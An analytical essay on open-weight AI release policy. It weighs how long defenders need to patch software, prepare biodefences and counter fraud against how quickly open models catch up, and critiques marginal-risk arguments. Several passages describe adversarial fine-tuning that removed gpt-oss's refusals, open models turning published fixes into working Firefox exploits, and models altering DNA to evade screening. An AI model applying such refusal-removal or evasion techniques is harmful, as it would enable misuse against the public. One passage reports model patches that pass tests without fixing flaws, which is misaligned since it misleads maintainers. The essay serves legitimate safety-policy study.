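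Companies repairing their own code did better. Customers of Anthropic's security tool used a weaker Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they didn't have to persuade a volunteer to make the fixes. Cornelißen's service reports a similar advantage from working carefully on a small scale. It says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 findings it sent them, each with evidence they could reproduce.

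AI could shorten the repair stage by writing patches, but so far it needs close supervision. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious, complex flaws under varied conditions. The models rarely blocked every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause.

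In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) questions whether defenders had a head start, disputing that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. If attackers could already find the same flaws with models they had, L was close to zero for the flaw-finding stage. Mozilla's tenfold increase counts against Schneier's view, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Anthropic agrees that public models find many flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at turning flaws into attacks.

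### Software: installing the repair

A patch protects users only after they install it. Although Firefox updates itself, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 19 days between Mozilla publishing a fix in its source code and shipping it to users. Microsoft's automatic update service takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of the company computers that use it, and 11 days to force a restart.

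These figures put D at roughly 44 days for well-run software: two weeks to write the patch, 19 days to ship it and 11 days to install it. That fits easily within a four-month lag if the maintainers start promptly and don't have hundreds of other flaws to deal with.

Most organisations are slower. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 a year earlier. They had completely fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent, even though such flaws should be the most urgent. These figures predate the surge in flaws discovered by AI. Factories and hospitals often have machines that they can update only during scheduled maintenance or when the manufacturer supplies new software. For these machines, D can exceed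 any lag that researchers have measured, and a few more months would still leave many of them exposed.

### When a fix helps the attacker

Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers. In 2017 the WannaCry attack struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it, and attackers have since become much faster. In 2026 an attacker had a working attack on government customers nine hours after a critical flaw was announced, a security researcher told Axios (*AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026). Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the OCaml programming language, reported seeing attackers probe a website about ten minutes after colleagues shared a fix for discussion (cited in Willison, 2026).

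Open models can now turn public security fixes into working attacks cheaply. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Each attack took less than two days and cost about $1,000 in computing, after the team had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early tests. Similar attempts on Chrome failed despite a budget of about $100,000, though the team doesn't take that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

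Firefox challenges the idea that defenders need only a few months. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, used it well and updates its browser faster than most companies do. An open model still broke into version after version, because each round of fixes gave it new information. For flaws like these, the time that matters is the gap between publishing a fix and installing it. Once a capable open model is available, delaying the next one does not shorten that gap.

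The earlier delay gave companies time to start releasing updates more often. Mozilla has moved from monthly to weekly updates between its main versions, and Google now updates Chrome weekly. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, but this takes coordination, which can fail. In October 2026, researchers using an OpenAI model found critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and planned to distribute the fix before announcing the flaws. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Hackening* that the secrecy broke down more than six hours early.

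### Why no disaster followed

If defenders had not finished by August, GLM-5.3 should have led to more attacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls that he saw little public evidence of this more than a month after the model's release. He had concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's weights had been public from April. By the end of October, after the PHP flaws and a series of other serious disclosures, he still largely held that view but was nervous about it.

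VulnCheck's records fit his earlier optimism. It credits Anthropic with finding 442 published flaws, and knows of two that attackers have used. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to reach a victim, avoid detection and gain something from the attack. So D can exceed L by months without causing a catastrophe, at least in the short run.

It is too early to call the delay unnecessary, though. Criminals need time to build a new model into their methods, and experts told Axios to expect two to three years in which attackers automate before defenders see the full benefit of AI. The events of October are also poor evidence about open models in particular, since a closed model helped find the PHP flaws.

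### Biology

Biological attacks may be harder to defend against than software attacks because defenders can't ship a repair over the internet. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that biology strongly favours attackers. He said a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case", citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. He was answering an open letter in which technology companies argued that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers.

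If Amodei is right, D is several years, so a lag of a few months is far too short. Even a longer lag might not help with vaccines, because scientists can't start work on a vaccine against a new virus until they know which virus it is, and they may not know that until people fall ill. In that case, keeping the model closed for another six months would delay the attack without giving scientists a head start on the vaccine.

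One reply is that many defences don't depend on knowing in advance which virus will appear. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against whole families of viruses. Governments can begin all of these before a dangerous model exists. In her view, the buffer for biology had already begun by 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Defenders have had well over a year since then, which makes them safer only if they used it to prepare.

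Another reply is that an attacker needs more than knowledge. Pilz and colleagues note that controls on laboratory equipment and DNA synthesis could stop someone who already has the instructions. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which opposes extraordinary restrictions on AI, observes that nuclear non-proliferation was somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. Governments can't control software flaws in that way, but they can check who orders DNA. It is uncertain whether such checks would stop a determined attacker, and Amodei wants each model tested before release to determine how large the danger is.

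These replies are good arguments for starting early. They give much weaker support to a developer's plan to publish a biologically dangerous model after six months, since a country is unlikely to build a screening system or a vaccine industry in that time.

### Fraud and persuasion

Protecting people from fraud is never finished, unlike repairing a particular software flaw. Scammers change their stories when a warning spreads, and new potential victims come along every year. Some defences can be completed, such as a bank's rule that staff must phone customers on a known number before every large transfer. Once staff follow the rule, a more convincing forged email is less useful to a scammer. But most of the work is continuous detection, for which D has no natural end and the condition L ≥ D can't hold.

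A lag can still help, because it can keep detectors ahead of the models that scammers use. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank needs a better model than the criminal has on the day of the attempt, so the gap in capability between the two models matters more to it than the length of the lag.

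That works for a bank because it sees the transaction, but a person who gets a persuasive call at home usually has no detector running. Pilz and colleagues note that protecting people from AI manipulation might require monitoring their private communications, which many would find worse than the risk. Political persuasion is harder still, since even with a perfect detector, someone would have to decide which arguments people should be allowed to hear. In these settings a delay postpones the harm, and defenders may be no better prepared when it ends.

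### Can a stronger model cancel a weaker one?

Some people go further and conclude from the leaders' advantage that a better closed model can always defend against a worse open one. D would then hardly matter, because defenders would never lose their lead. Toner thinks this defense works to some extent in some cases but doesn't want to rely on it.

A delay most plausibly helps defenders in software security, where they can search for flaws before attackers do. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender's model finds 95, which the maintainers repair. The attacker's weaker model then searches for the remaining five. If it has a 50 percent chance of finding each one, it finds at least one 97 percent of the time. If the five are so obscure that its chance with each is only 1 percent, that figure falls to about 5 percent.

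The lead helps defenders if their stronger model finds nearly every flaw that an attacker's weaker model could. If each model finds flaws that the other misses, the attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders' model didn't find. VulnCheck reports that Anthropic has marked more than 1,600 of its findings as duplicates, which suggests that separate searches often find the same flaws. This is encouraging for defenders who repair flaws quickly.

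Pilz and colleagues add that a large developer can run many more copies of its model than most attackers can, which would help defenders even if attackers' models became as good. But someone would still have to install updates on hospital equipment. A defensive model may also need permission to enter sensitive networks and act without waiting for human approval, which creates its own risks.

A lead in capability helps defenders least when an attacker needs to succeed only once and the defence requires physical work. Pilz and colleagues warn that even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker model. If it did, people would still have to test the treatment, manufacture it and get it to patients while the disease spread.

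## Why an old model can still be too dangerous to open

An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the job, even if better ones exist. A model's age and how far it lags behind the best models therefore don't show whether it is safe to open.

Suppose a company has a line of models called Heron, and every one of them can guide someone with no laboratory training through making a known pathogen. This takes three weeks with the newest model and four months with the oldest, Heron 1. The company publishes Heron 1's weights when the model is two years old and far down every ranking. Anyone who downloads it can still make the pathogen in four months, so in this respect Heron 1 is as unfit for release as the newest model.

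A developer that accepts this reasoning needs an absolute threshold above which it won't release a model, however far ahead other models are. This can conflict with a rule based on age. OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025 and ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate software by itself, that July. It judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biology but treated ChatGPT Agent as High, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Both models are now more than a year old and well behind GPT-6. If OpenAI had promised to publish its models after a year, it would have to release both, even though a rule against publishing models at the High level would block ChatGPT Agent.

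The case against opening an old model depends on three claims: some abilities are too dangerous to publish, tests can show whether a model has them, and defences have not improved enough since the model's launch to make those abilities harmless.

### Where developers draw the line

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that allows them to create known biological threats. "Counterfactual" means they could not have got the same help elsewhere. Meta calls a model "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to one of several catastrophic scenarios. Its chemical and biological scenarios range from a small group with little skill completing difficult laboratory work to a well-funded team of experts designing a new biological agent faster.

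A company can still sell access to a closed model above either threshold if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. An open model loses many of those safeguards, so crossing either threshold comes close to ruling out its release.

A model can be too dangerous to release even if danger rises gradually and any exact line is arbitrary. Suppose 1,000 people around the world would try to make a pathogen, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. On average, that gives 0.01 successful attempts. A model that raises each person's chance to 1 in 1,000 brings the average to one. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether to stop at 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 5,000, but that doesn't justify releasing a model that would lead to one attack on average.

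Ordinary users also lose interest in a model as better ones appear, but it stays just as useful to this kind of attacker. Waiting to release a model with a dangerous ability can therefore reduce the benefits of release without reducing the risk, although researchers may still want the weights.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers had often supported open releases by reporting how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that these rates describe only the model as released. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, they tried to make it as dangerous as possible. They imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch.

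They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. They used public and internal biology questions, along with laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. They added the protocols because early tests showed that the model trailed experts most at finding such errors.

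The training made the model much better at many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It did well on written questions about creating a biological threat but fell short of experts at correcting faulty protocols. For one new test, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used but could not find online, then introduced mistakes. An expert needed only 36.4 percent to reach the top fifth, and every model scored below that, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

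Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge and lower than o3 on the other internal biology tests. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so these results suggested that gpt-oss was too.

The team trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a program to retrieve hidden text. The model could use a command line and the web, though the team blocked sites that gave away the answers. This training barely helped. On professional-level challenges the model finished three points behind o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging how long a command would take or abandoning a promising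 approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI did not fine-tune those three models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

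This is strong evidence about what a capable attacker could have done with gpt-oss in August 2025, though the team may have missed some of the model's potential. The team used a small set of training data that included no previously unknown flaws in real software, relied on simple tool setups, and did not try to restore the biological knowledge OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

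Wallace and colleagues also warn about judging each release only against existing open models. If every new model is three points better than the last, no single release looks important, but after ten releases the best open model is 30 points better and may have crossed the High threshold. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach it.

### Muse Spark above the line

Muse Spark is a harder case because Meta put the closed version above its threshold and later published weights from the same model line. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) says the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological catastrophe.

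Part of the evidence came from 44 tasks that Meta designed with the British firm Faculty. They cover obstacles that usually stop attackers, such as producing an agent or keeping a plan secret. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points on average, and "likely enabling" at 70 percent. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model was at least "possibly enabling". Meta did not name the open models and left out tasks that the third one refused.

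| Obstacles | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 67% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Biological | 50% | 56% | 25% | 29% |
| Planning and secrecy | 92% | 92% | 62% | 33% |

Open model A did slightly better than Muse Spark on the biological tasks and equally well on planning. If these scores helped put Muse Spark above the risk threshold, it is hard to see why open model A, which anyone could already download, would fall below it. Meta did not rate the open model.

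The scores could underestimate or overestimate the danger. Meta gave the models no tools or internet access, so it treats the results as a lower bound. But the experts disagreed about which mistakes would make an attack fail, and Meta based its results on points alone, so a procedure could earn 70 percent of the points and still contain an error that ruins the batch. A separate group of specialists read some of Muse Spark's answers and agreed that the answers could lower the barriers for an attacker.

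Meta released the model because it believed its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Several of these safeguards were separate from the model's weights, including monitoring users over long periods and deterring people who kept making dangerous requests. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users would not have the weights. It promised further reports if it released the model in a substantially different setting.

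In June, Meta published the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) for a closed variant of Muse Spark, and in July it published the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) for the next version. In the July report, Meta kept the high-risk rating for chemistry and biology and said it could no longer rule out high risk in hacking. With its safeguards on, Muse Spark 1.1 refused 97.7 percent of dangerous biology requests and 99.8 percent of dangerous chemistry requests. Those figures describe Meta's whole service, so they don't show how often a downloaded copy would refuse.

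Muse Spark Open is based on version 1.2, which would also have been high risk without safeguards unless it was much weaker in chemistry and biology than its predecessor. Meta intended the extra safety training to make up for the missing filters. But the software that PyTorch announced on release day supports reinforcement learning, which Wallace and colleagues had used to remove nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals. Meta may have made its model more resistant, but confirming this would require a test.

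Meta assessed the open version separately before concluding that it met the release thresholds, and put detailed results in the model card. Meta's launch post describes strong safeguards but does not mention adversarial fine-tuning, the test that matters most for public weights. In the model card, as Lambert quotes it, Meta recommends that users add their own guardrails, which an attacker would not do.

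How the model passed is therefore unclear. Meta may have found that the safety training was difficult to remove, or that the model stayed below the threshold without it. It may also have considered that people could already download stronger models. Its rules may have changed too, since it assessed the April and July models under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and the open one under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. If Meta relied on the extra training alone, it treated that safeguard as permanent even though a downloader may be able to remove it.

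### Old weights can learn new tricks

A model that is below the threshold when it is released may cross it later. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys ways to improve a finished model, such as giving it tools, prompting it better or having it choose among several answers. The paper measures each improvement by how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Most methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

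Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training becomes more efficient implies that a fivefold gain equals about 11 months of progress. A new method with a gain that large could bring a year-old model most of the way to a current model trained with the same compute. Developers could apply the method to the current model too and keep it ahead, but that lead wouldn't make the old model safe to release if it had crossed an absolute threshold for dangerous capability.

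Those 2023 estimates come from much weaker models, but newer cases support the same conclusion. When Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, it could not have tested for the gains that DeepSeek later got by training the model on R1's outputs, because R1 did not exist yet.

More training can also raise dangerous skills quickly. Moonshot used it to more than double Kimi K3's hacking score in about three months. Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta built on the April model, solved 92.9 percent of the challenges in Cybench, a public hacking test, compared with 65.4 percent for its predecessor. Both companies were improving their own models with large budgets, so an ordinary criminal could not expect to match them, though a rival developer or a government might.

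Some gains require no training. Muse Spark 1.1's Cybench score rose from 35.4 percent with the smallest output limit to 92.9 percent with the largest. On another test, in which it had to trigger known flaws in real software, it rarely used a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. It succeeded 73 percent of the time when it used one and 57 percent when it didn't. The model may have used the debugger on easier tasks, but Meta attributes the pattern to inconsistent use of tools rather than a lack of ability. A user who told the model to use a debugger more often might get better results from the same weights.

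The gpt-oss study is the main evidence against this view. The version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for hacking gained little from the further training, which Wallace and colleagues attributed to the extensive training the model had already received. But developers have since reduced the weaknesses they described, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, in newer models. An attacker who fine-tuned gpt-oss today could borrow those developers' methods or train it on a newer model's successful attempts.

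A developer testing a model before release can use only the methods that exist at the time, so it needs a margin between the most dangerous result its testers can produce and the threshold. The margin should be larger for models that have had little training in using tools. Nobody has shown how wide it should be, but a few months of extra training raised Muse Spark's Cybench score by 27 points, so a margin of two or three points would be too small for hacking.

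### What happened when novices tried

High scores on biology tests don't prove that a model can help someone in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether models gave 153 novices such help between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use AI models and 76 to one that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus from genetic material.

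Four people with AI and five without it completed the core set of tasks. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

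These results count against the view that models from mid-2025 or earlier can already enable beginners to make viruses. They also suggest that written tests exaggerate the danger. Every model in OpenAI's gpt-oss comparison scored above the average expert on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, yet most of the novices in the trial couldn't finish the work. OpenAI may have set its threshold too low when, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT Agent as High without firm evidence that the model could give a novice this kind of help.

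The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on the main result, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The trial also tested novices, so its results are weak evidence about people with some training, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

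A developer could reasonably cite the trial when publishing a model from early 2025, if it had also tested a fine-tuned version. The trial gives much less support for opening a model from 2026, even if the model is two years old when its weights are released. It also doesn't cover a 2025 model that someone has since retrained with 2026 methods.

A delay before release could be useful because it gives the developer time to run such a trial on the model it plans to publish. Hong and colleagues needed about three months in the laboratory and published their results about six months later. Muse Spark 1.2 was 71 days old when Meta released its weights, so no one had had enough time to complete a similar study of it.

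### When defences move the line

A model's danger also depends on the defenses it faces. An old hacking model can become safer without changing if defenders have already repaired every flaw it can find. A developer could check this by fine-tuning the old model and testing it on current software. If it could no longer break in, that would be a good reason to publish it, even though it would have been too dangerous at launch. The result would eventually go out of date, because maintainers keep adding new code and publishing fixes that attackers can study.

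In biology, checks on orders for synthetic DNA could play a similar role, but models are also getting better at evading them. Meta tested whether Muse Spark could alter DNA sequences so that screening software would not recognise them. The April model scored 54 out of 100 and the July model scored 63. This was a computer test, and real suppliers may use other checks, but the results show why a developer can't assume that a new defence will stop its old model.

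The owner of Heron 1 could therefore have a sound reason to publish the model one day. The owner would need evidence that people using a fine-tuned copy now fail at a step they would once have completed, such as buying the DNA. If suppliers still fill the order two years later, the model is as dangerous as it was at launch.

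## Whether a release adds anything to what is already available

The maker of Heron 1 might accept that its model can help someone make a pathogen and still want to publish it, because another company has already published a model that helps just as much. Anyone who wanted to make a pathogen could use that model instead, so keeping Heron 1 closed would protect nobody. Thinking Machines used this argument, known as the argument from marginal risk, to defend the release of Inkling.

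### What marginal risk compares

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models and older technology, such as web search. By this measure, an open model that repeats facts about viruses from Wikipedia adds no marginal risk.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for estimating marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk without open models, describes the existing defences, gathers evidence of what open models add, judges how easily people could defend against the addition, and states the assumptions. Only one of the seven earlier misuse studies checked in the paper completed all six steps. This left it unknown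 in most cases whether the marginal risk was large or small.

The team also assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They judged it low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers had long had automated tools, defenders could use the same models on their own code, and the team knew of no criminals who had succeeded with open models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had made such images in Photoshop for years, but someone could now adapt an open image model to a particular person and pass it on to others who had no skill. Many of these models could run on a phone or laptop, so people were already doing serious harm with models far smaller than any flagship.

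The result for security flaws now looks out of date. It depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and open models have since become good enough to build working attacks on current versions of Firefox. An estimate of marginal risk applies to one kind of misuse at one time, so a company can't reuse it for its next model.

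In its 2024 report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) counted a risk as marginal, or added, only if it was greater than the risks from closed models, from other technology and lesser AI models, and from weights already released. A company that points to a rival's open model is relying on the last condition. NTIA included it because a government that restricts a new model can't recall the old ones. But it warned that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another.

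### Behind the flagship, ahead of other open models

A model can be a generation old at the company that made it and still be the best that anyone can download. Muse Spark Open came close, though it was one series behind Meta's flagship, Muse Wonder, when Meta published it. Lambert calls it the strongest American open model by quite some margin, and places it above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. If the Chinese developers had published nothing, it would have greatly extended what people could download, even though it would have been just as far behind Muse Wonder.

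Beam is Reflection's first model, so the company has no stronger one. But Lambert ranks it below Muse Spark Open, so publishing Beam's weights would add little to the general ability already available.

Confusing how a model compares with closed models and how it compares with open ones can lead to the wrong safety checks. Tse and colleagues recommend basing the effort spent on safety on how close a model is to the best closed models, with simplified evaluation for models well below them. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking, but no open model was better. That gap could have justified lighter checks, although GLM-5.3 was the model that most needed thorough ones.

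The comparison also has to cover each dangerous skill separately. Muse Spark Open trailed Kimi K3 at programming but beat every rival Meta listed at choosing software tools. A company that compared only overall scores would miss whatever that advantage adds to an attack.

### Waiting until rivals catch up

Suppose a rival reaches some level of ability a certain number of months after the best closed models. A developer that waits at least that long before publishing its own model adds no new capability. If it waits less time, attackers get the ability earlier by the difference.

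Defenders need the same amount of time, D, however fast rivals move. If rivals publish first, after g months, and D is longer than g, the world is exposed for D − g months, whatever the developer does.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking have ranged from ten months in 2025 to four in 2026, so the table uses those two values for g. The other assumptions are that slower organisations need eight months to repair their software, that a country needs three years to build up its defences against a new biological threat, and that defenders start work on the day the closed model appears.

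| | g = 10 months | g = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest wait that adds no capability | 10 months | 4 months |
| Software, D = 8 months: time exposed | None | 4 months |
| Biology, D = 36 months: time exposed | 26 months | 32 months |

The software defenders need eight months to finish their repairs. If g, the time before any open model arrives, is ten months, they finish two months early. If g is four months, they are halfway through when the open model arrives. In both cases, a developer that waits exactly g months can correctly report that its release added no capability, even though half the repairs are still unfinished in the second case. In biology, the developer can say the same while the country is almost three years from being ready.

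Suppose the developer publishes after two months when g is four. This adds two months of exposure in both fields. For software, the total rises from four months to six, an increase of 50 percent. For biology, it rises from 32 months to 34, an increase of about 6 percent. A company can therefore more easily describe its own contribution as a small share of the problem in fields where defence is slower.

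A developer deciding how long to wait before a release also has to use the right estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. On a general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the best closed models of 64 days earlier, but at hacking it was about five months behind. A company that waited only 64 days would have released that level of hacking ability about three months before a rival did.

Nobody knows g until the rival releases its model. NTIA notes that most research covers models already released, so evidence about the next model may come too late to inform a decision. NTIA's report recommended that the government track the lag, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. A cautious developer would wait for the rival's weights, fine-tune both models for the same dangerous task and compare them. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other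 open models but fine-tuned only its own.

### Many small steps

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small gains could carry open models past a danger threshold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning. This can happen even if every comparison between a new release and what is already available is accurate.

*marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. A developer whose next model would add too much risk can release several intermediate versions instead, passing the test each time while moving at the same pace. More developers speed this up. Suppose a rule lets each release raise the total risk by 1 percent. One company that publishes once a year raises it by 1 percent a year. If ten companies each publish once a month, and each release builds on the one before, the risk more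 than triples in a year (1.01^120 ≈ 3.3), even though all 120 releases comply with the rule.

The problem comes from measuring each model against a baseline that keeps changing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two baselines. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, while a pre-AI baseline stays fixed at, for example, the technology of 2023. If people scored 10 on a test of dangerous laboratory work with 2023 technology, 60 with the best open model and 61 with a new one, the new model would add one point on the post-AI baseline and 51 on the pre-AI baseline.

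Companies often don't specify what they are comparing a release with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

The fixed baseline has a drawback too. It would count 51 points against the new model, although withholding the model would lower what people can do by only one point. A developer needs the post-AI figure to estimate the effect of this release, and therefore how much it can change by itself. It also needs the pre-AI figure to estimate how far the danger has grown, so that it can notice if it is taking part in something unacceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a stable level of tolerable risk before making any marginal comparison. It adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low even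 as models improve, so the drift isn't inevitable.

Open models don't always advance in small steps. When GLM-5.3 came out, a comparison with existing open models would have shown a large increase in hacking ability. The small-steps objection applies more to later developers, each of which releases a model slightly better than or level with the last.

### When developers cite each other

Suppose the company that makes Heron and a rival with an equally capable model both plan to release their models openly in six months. Each can truthfully argue that withholding its own model would achieve nothing, since people would use the other one. If having such a model available leads to ten extra attacks, each company's marginal contribution is zero, because the attacks would still happen if it alone withheld its model, but the two companies together caused all ten.

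*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a worker with jobs at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have got cancer anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker.

By October 2025, at least six companies had safety policies that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's policy had a similar clause, but it also required the company to confirm the rival's position rigorously, announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. That last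 condition would be hard to meet if OpenAI published a model's weights and the rival's model was also open, because users could remove many of the safeguards from both.

These clauses let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Every other company can then treat that model as part of the baseline. Williams and colleagues compare this to an airline asking a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers, a request they find it hard to imagine succeeding.

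When two companies have equally capable models, only the second to publish can cite an equal model that is already open. Each therefore has a reason to hope the other goes first, and to present its own release as a response.

### Equal models can reach different people

Two models with the same test scores can differ in how much harm they enable. According to Williams and colleagues, a second dangerous model adds no misuse risk only if attackers know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both.

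Lambert observes that Western open models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, which bears on the first two conditions. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a capable open model if it were convenient, and 200 of them already use a Chinese one. Then an equally capable American model comes out with better-known apps and more tutorials, and another 300 start misusing it. The most capable open models are no more capable than before, but the number of people misusing one has risen from 200 to 500.

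This argument is weaker for determined attackers. Lambert is describing general use, much of it by companies, and a company may avoid Chinese models because of its customers or lawyers. A criminal group has fewer such worries. Someone willing to spend months making a weapon will probably also take the few hours needed to find the best model. Adoption matters more for opportunistic harm, such as the sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues studied, which many people made once it became easy.

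The number of people using a model matters most for accidents, because these happen to ordinary users. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. If thousands of products are built on one popular model, they can all have the same flaw. More users then mean more harm, unless they have switched from an open model with the same problems. Lambert reports that demand for open models is growing quickly, so many users of a new one are probably not switching from another.

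A new model that is only as capable as existing ones may also be easier or cheaper to run. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on a desktop computer, Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio. Price matters for any attack that someone can repeat. If each attempt costs $10 and has a 1 percent chance of success, a budget of $1,000 buys 100 attempts and a 63 percent chance that at least one works. If a new model has the same success rate but costs $5 per attempt, the same budget gives an 87 percent chance. A test that measures only success per attempt would not show this difference.

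Attackers may combine models, so a model with average overall scores can still add risk if it has a skill that other open models lack. For example, it might choose the right tools for a plan that a model that is better at programming then carries out.

### What refusing alone achieves

The main reply to these objections is that one company's restraint changes little. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* gives an extreme example. Three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and there is a 10 percent chance that the first to succeed has made its system safe. The chance of catastrophe is about 89 percent, and it falls only to about 86 percent if one developer drops out.

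The essay's author accepted the correction but said it matters less when the risks are smaller. If each developer had a 1 percent chance of building such a system, one dropping out would cut the danger by about a third. The same reasoning applies to publishing weights. Refusing to publish achieves almost nothing once a rival has published an equal model that attackers can use just as easily, but it can achieve a great deal when nobody else has published and it is uncertain whether anyone will.

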